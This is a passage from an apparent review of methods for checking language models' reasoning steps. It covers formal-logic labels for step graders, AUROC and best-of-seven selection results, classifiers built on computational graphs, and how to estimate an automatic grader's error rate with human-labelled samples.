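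Z3 checks a logic step by testing whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. If a model concludes B from A and "if A then B", the step is correct because B can't be false while both premises are true. If the model concludes C from B and "if A then B", the step is incorrect because C could be false while both premises are true. Each step may use the model's earlier conclusions, right or wrong, so these labels are the logical counterpart of own-value labels.

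Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the labels and measured their AUROC on ProcessBench. AUROC is the chance that a grader ranks a random correct step above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. Training raised the average from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. Llama's starting score suggests that it could tell correct steps from incorrect ones better than chance before this training. These figures aren't comparable with Chi and Wang's F1 scores because AUROC needs no cut-off and doesn't require a grader to judge a whole solution correctly.

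The researchers also had each grader pick one of seven solutions, scoring each solution by its weakest step. The table shows how often the chosen solution was right.

| Type of question | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic in ordinary language | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
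| General knowledge, without mathematics | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Schedules, tracking objects and sorting words | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

Llama's biggest gains were on tasks unlike its training problems, while none of Qwen's gains in the last three rows was statistically significant. Training Llama only on the Isabelle labels also improved its choices on a logic benchmark, from 39.2% to 44.0%. The model may therefore have learned something general about judging steps, rather than particular rules of inference. For Qwen 3 4B, a newer and stronger model, the average over five benchmarks rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%.

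Kamoi and colleagues acknowledge that formal labels may make graders too strict about harmless approximations. In one example, a solution to a problem about an integer *x* correctly found that *x* must be between 4.2 and 5.444…, but rounded the upper limit to 5.44. The answer is 5 either way. The untrained Llama grader gave this step a score of 1.00, while the trained one gave it 0.68.

### Whether errors look alike inside the model

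Even if a grader works on several tasks, the errors it finds may have different causes inside the model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* tested whether the internal signs of an error are the same across tasks. The researchers replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with components that are easier to interpret. For each reasoning step, they built a graph of which features influenced which others. A classifier used properties of this graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected, to predict whether the step was wrong.

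The researchers used three kinds of problem. A simple program parsed and evaluated every step in generated Boolean and arithmetic problems, so those labels were exact. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems written by people, a larger language model judged the steps and the researchers reviewed many of its labels by hand. The table gives the classifier's AUROC. The last row gives the AUROC of the best alternative method for each task, which in every case uses only the model's output probabilities or scores.

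| Training problems | Boolean test | Arithmetic test | Word-problem test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best alternative method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The error signals mostly did not carry over from one kind of problem to another. In six tests on a new kind of problem, the classifier did worse than the best alternative method five times and worse than guessing twice. A classifier trained on all three kinds did well on arithmetic and word problems, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error signal. But on word problems it beat the classifier trained only on them by just 0.4 points, which is too little to show that the synthetic problems helped.

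These results count against the claim that the same error mechanism recurs, but don't disprove it. The word-problem labels are less reliable than the others, which would lower any score that depends on them. Properties such as the number of active features may also vary with a step's wording or length, so the same kind of mistake could produce different graphs in different tasks.

The researchers also intervened in one arithmetic problem, 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced it to a feature associated with multiplication. When they switched the feature off, the model added 7 and reached the right answer of 147. Testing whether the same feature causes the same mistake in word problems would give more direct evidence of a shared mechanism than comparing classifiers.

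In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on models' activations to predict a statement's depth in a reasoning graph, its distance from other statements, and which statements are directly connected. The probes recovered this structure on ProofWriter's logic problems, GSM8K and a programming benchmark, although for the last two the researchers had to construct the graphs from worked solutions. This result is compatible with the failure of the error classifiers, because a model can represent how statements depend on each other in every task and still make different kinds of mistakes in each.

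### Designs that bridge the gap

One way to find out which difference between a testbed and ordinary text matters is to write the same problem in several forms. Here is a simple logic problem in three:

| Form | Problem |
|---|---|
| Symbols | Facts: a, b. Rule: `c :- a, b`. Does c follow? |
| Template | Alice is furry. Alice is a vertebrate. Alice is a mammal if Alice is furry and Alice is a vertebrate. Is Alice a mammal? |
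| Free prose | The zoo's new arrival, Alice, has a backbone and a thick coat. The keepers class any furry vertebrate as a mammal. Is that how they would class Alice? |

All three versions have the same answer and require the same inference. If a model fails only on the prose, it is probably having trouble extracting the facts. If it fails on all three once the proof reaches a certain depth, it is more likely having trouble applying the rules. A model could also answer from its knowledge of animals, so a fourth version with invented categories would be useful. Someone also has to check that the free prose hasn't dropped or added a premise.

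The comparison works only if everything else stays the same. *Evaluating Step-by-Step Reasoning through Symbolic Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses equivalent symbolic and prose versions of family-relationship problems. In one problem, the prose version is a story that mentions Ashley's daughter Lillian and Lillian's brother Nicholas, and the model has to work out that Nicholas is Ashley's son. The symbolic version lists the same two relationships as database entries.

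The symbolic method was more than 25% more accurate than reasoning in prose on problems longer than the examples. But the symbolic method used GPT-2 with a second model that replaced each sentence GPT-2 wrote with the most similar database entry. The prose method used larger models without this correction, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the symbols.

Another approach is to derive a prediction in the testbed and test it elsewhere without adjusting it. Bottman and Oblomkov tested their reward threshold this way on code and school mathematics, without fitting any constants. Success is informative because such a prediction can fail. Some findings weaken outside their original setting. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their maze experiment on a pretrained model, swapped traces no longer had a clear advantage over training on answers alone.

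Researchers can use a small human-labeled sample to judge how far to trust an automatic grader on real text. The sample must include steps the grader accepted as well as steps it flagged, because checking only flagged steps would miss the errors it accepted. Suppose a grader flags 10% of all steps, and people check 200 flagged and 200 accepted steps and find that 60% of the flagged ones and 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. The overall error rate is then 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%, and the grader has caught only 57% of the errors.

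A sample of 200 accepted steps gives only a rough estimate. If 10 of them are wrong, the true error rate among accepted steps could be about 3% to 9%, and that uncertainty alone puts the overall error rate anywhere from about 8% to 14%. Annotators will also disagree about some steps when a question has disputed premises. Researchers should report how often this happens, because discarding those steps would make the open-ended task look more like the testbed.

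### The case for and against simple models

*Position* (2025), which objects to treating traces as human-like thought, makes a practical case for studying simple models. It says that the traces of general reasoning models may be impossible to evaluate directly, but a program can formally verify the traces of a model that learned to imitate a solver. The computational-graph study similarly uses a standard model because a specialised reasoning model's searching and backtracking can hide what happens in a single step.

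*Position* also argues that if models trained entirely on correct traces still write invalid ones, there is little reason to expect reinforcement learning that rewards only answers to make traces more valid. This assumes that what holds for small models trained to imitate a solver also holds for general models. Even the small maze models didn't all behave alike. After reinforcement learning, trace validity among right answers fell sharply in one model but rose slightly in another.

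Simple testbeds may leave out the errors that matter most. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their error templates may not cover the range of mistakes in open-ended reasoning, and that their method best suits subjects with an explicit logical form. More training traces won't fix this if they all come from the same templates. In the question about driving to Vienna, a model is more likely to assume the wrong fuel consumption than to multiply incorrectly, and a checker that doesn't test the model's premises would mark every step correct.
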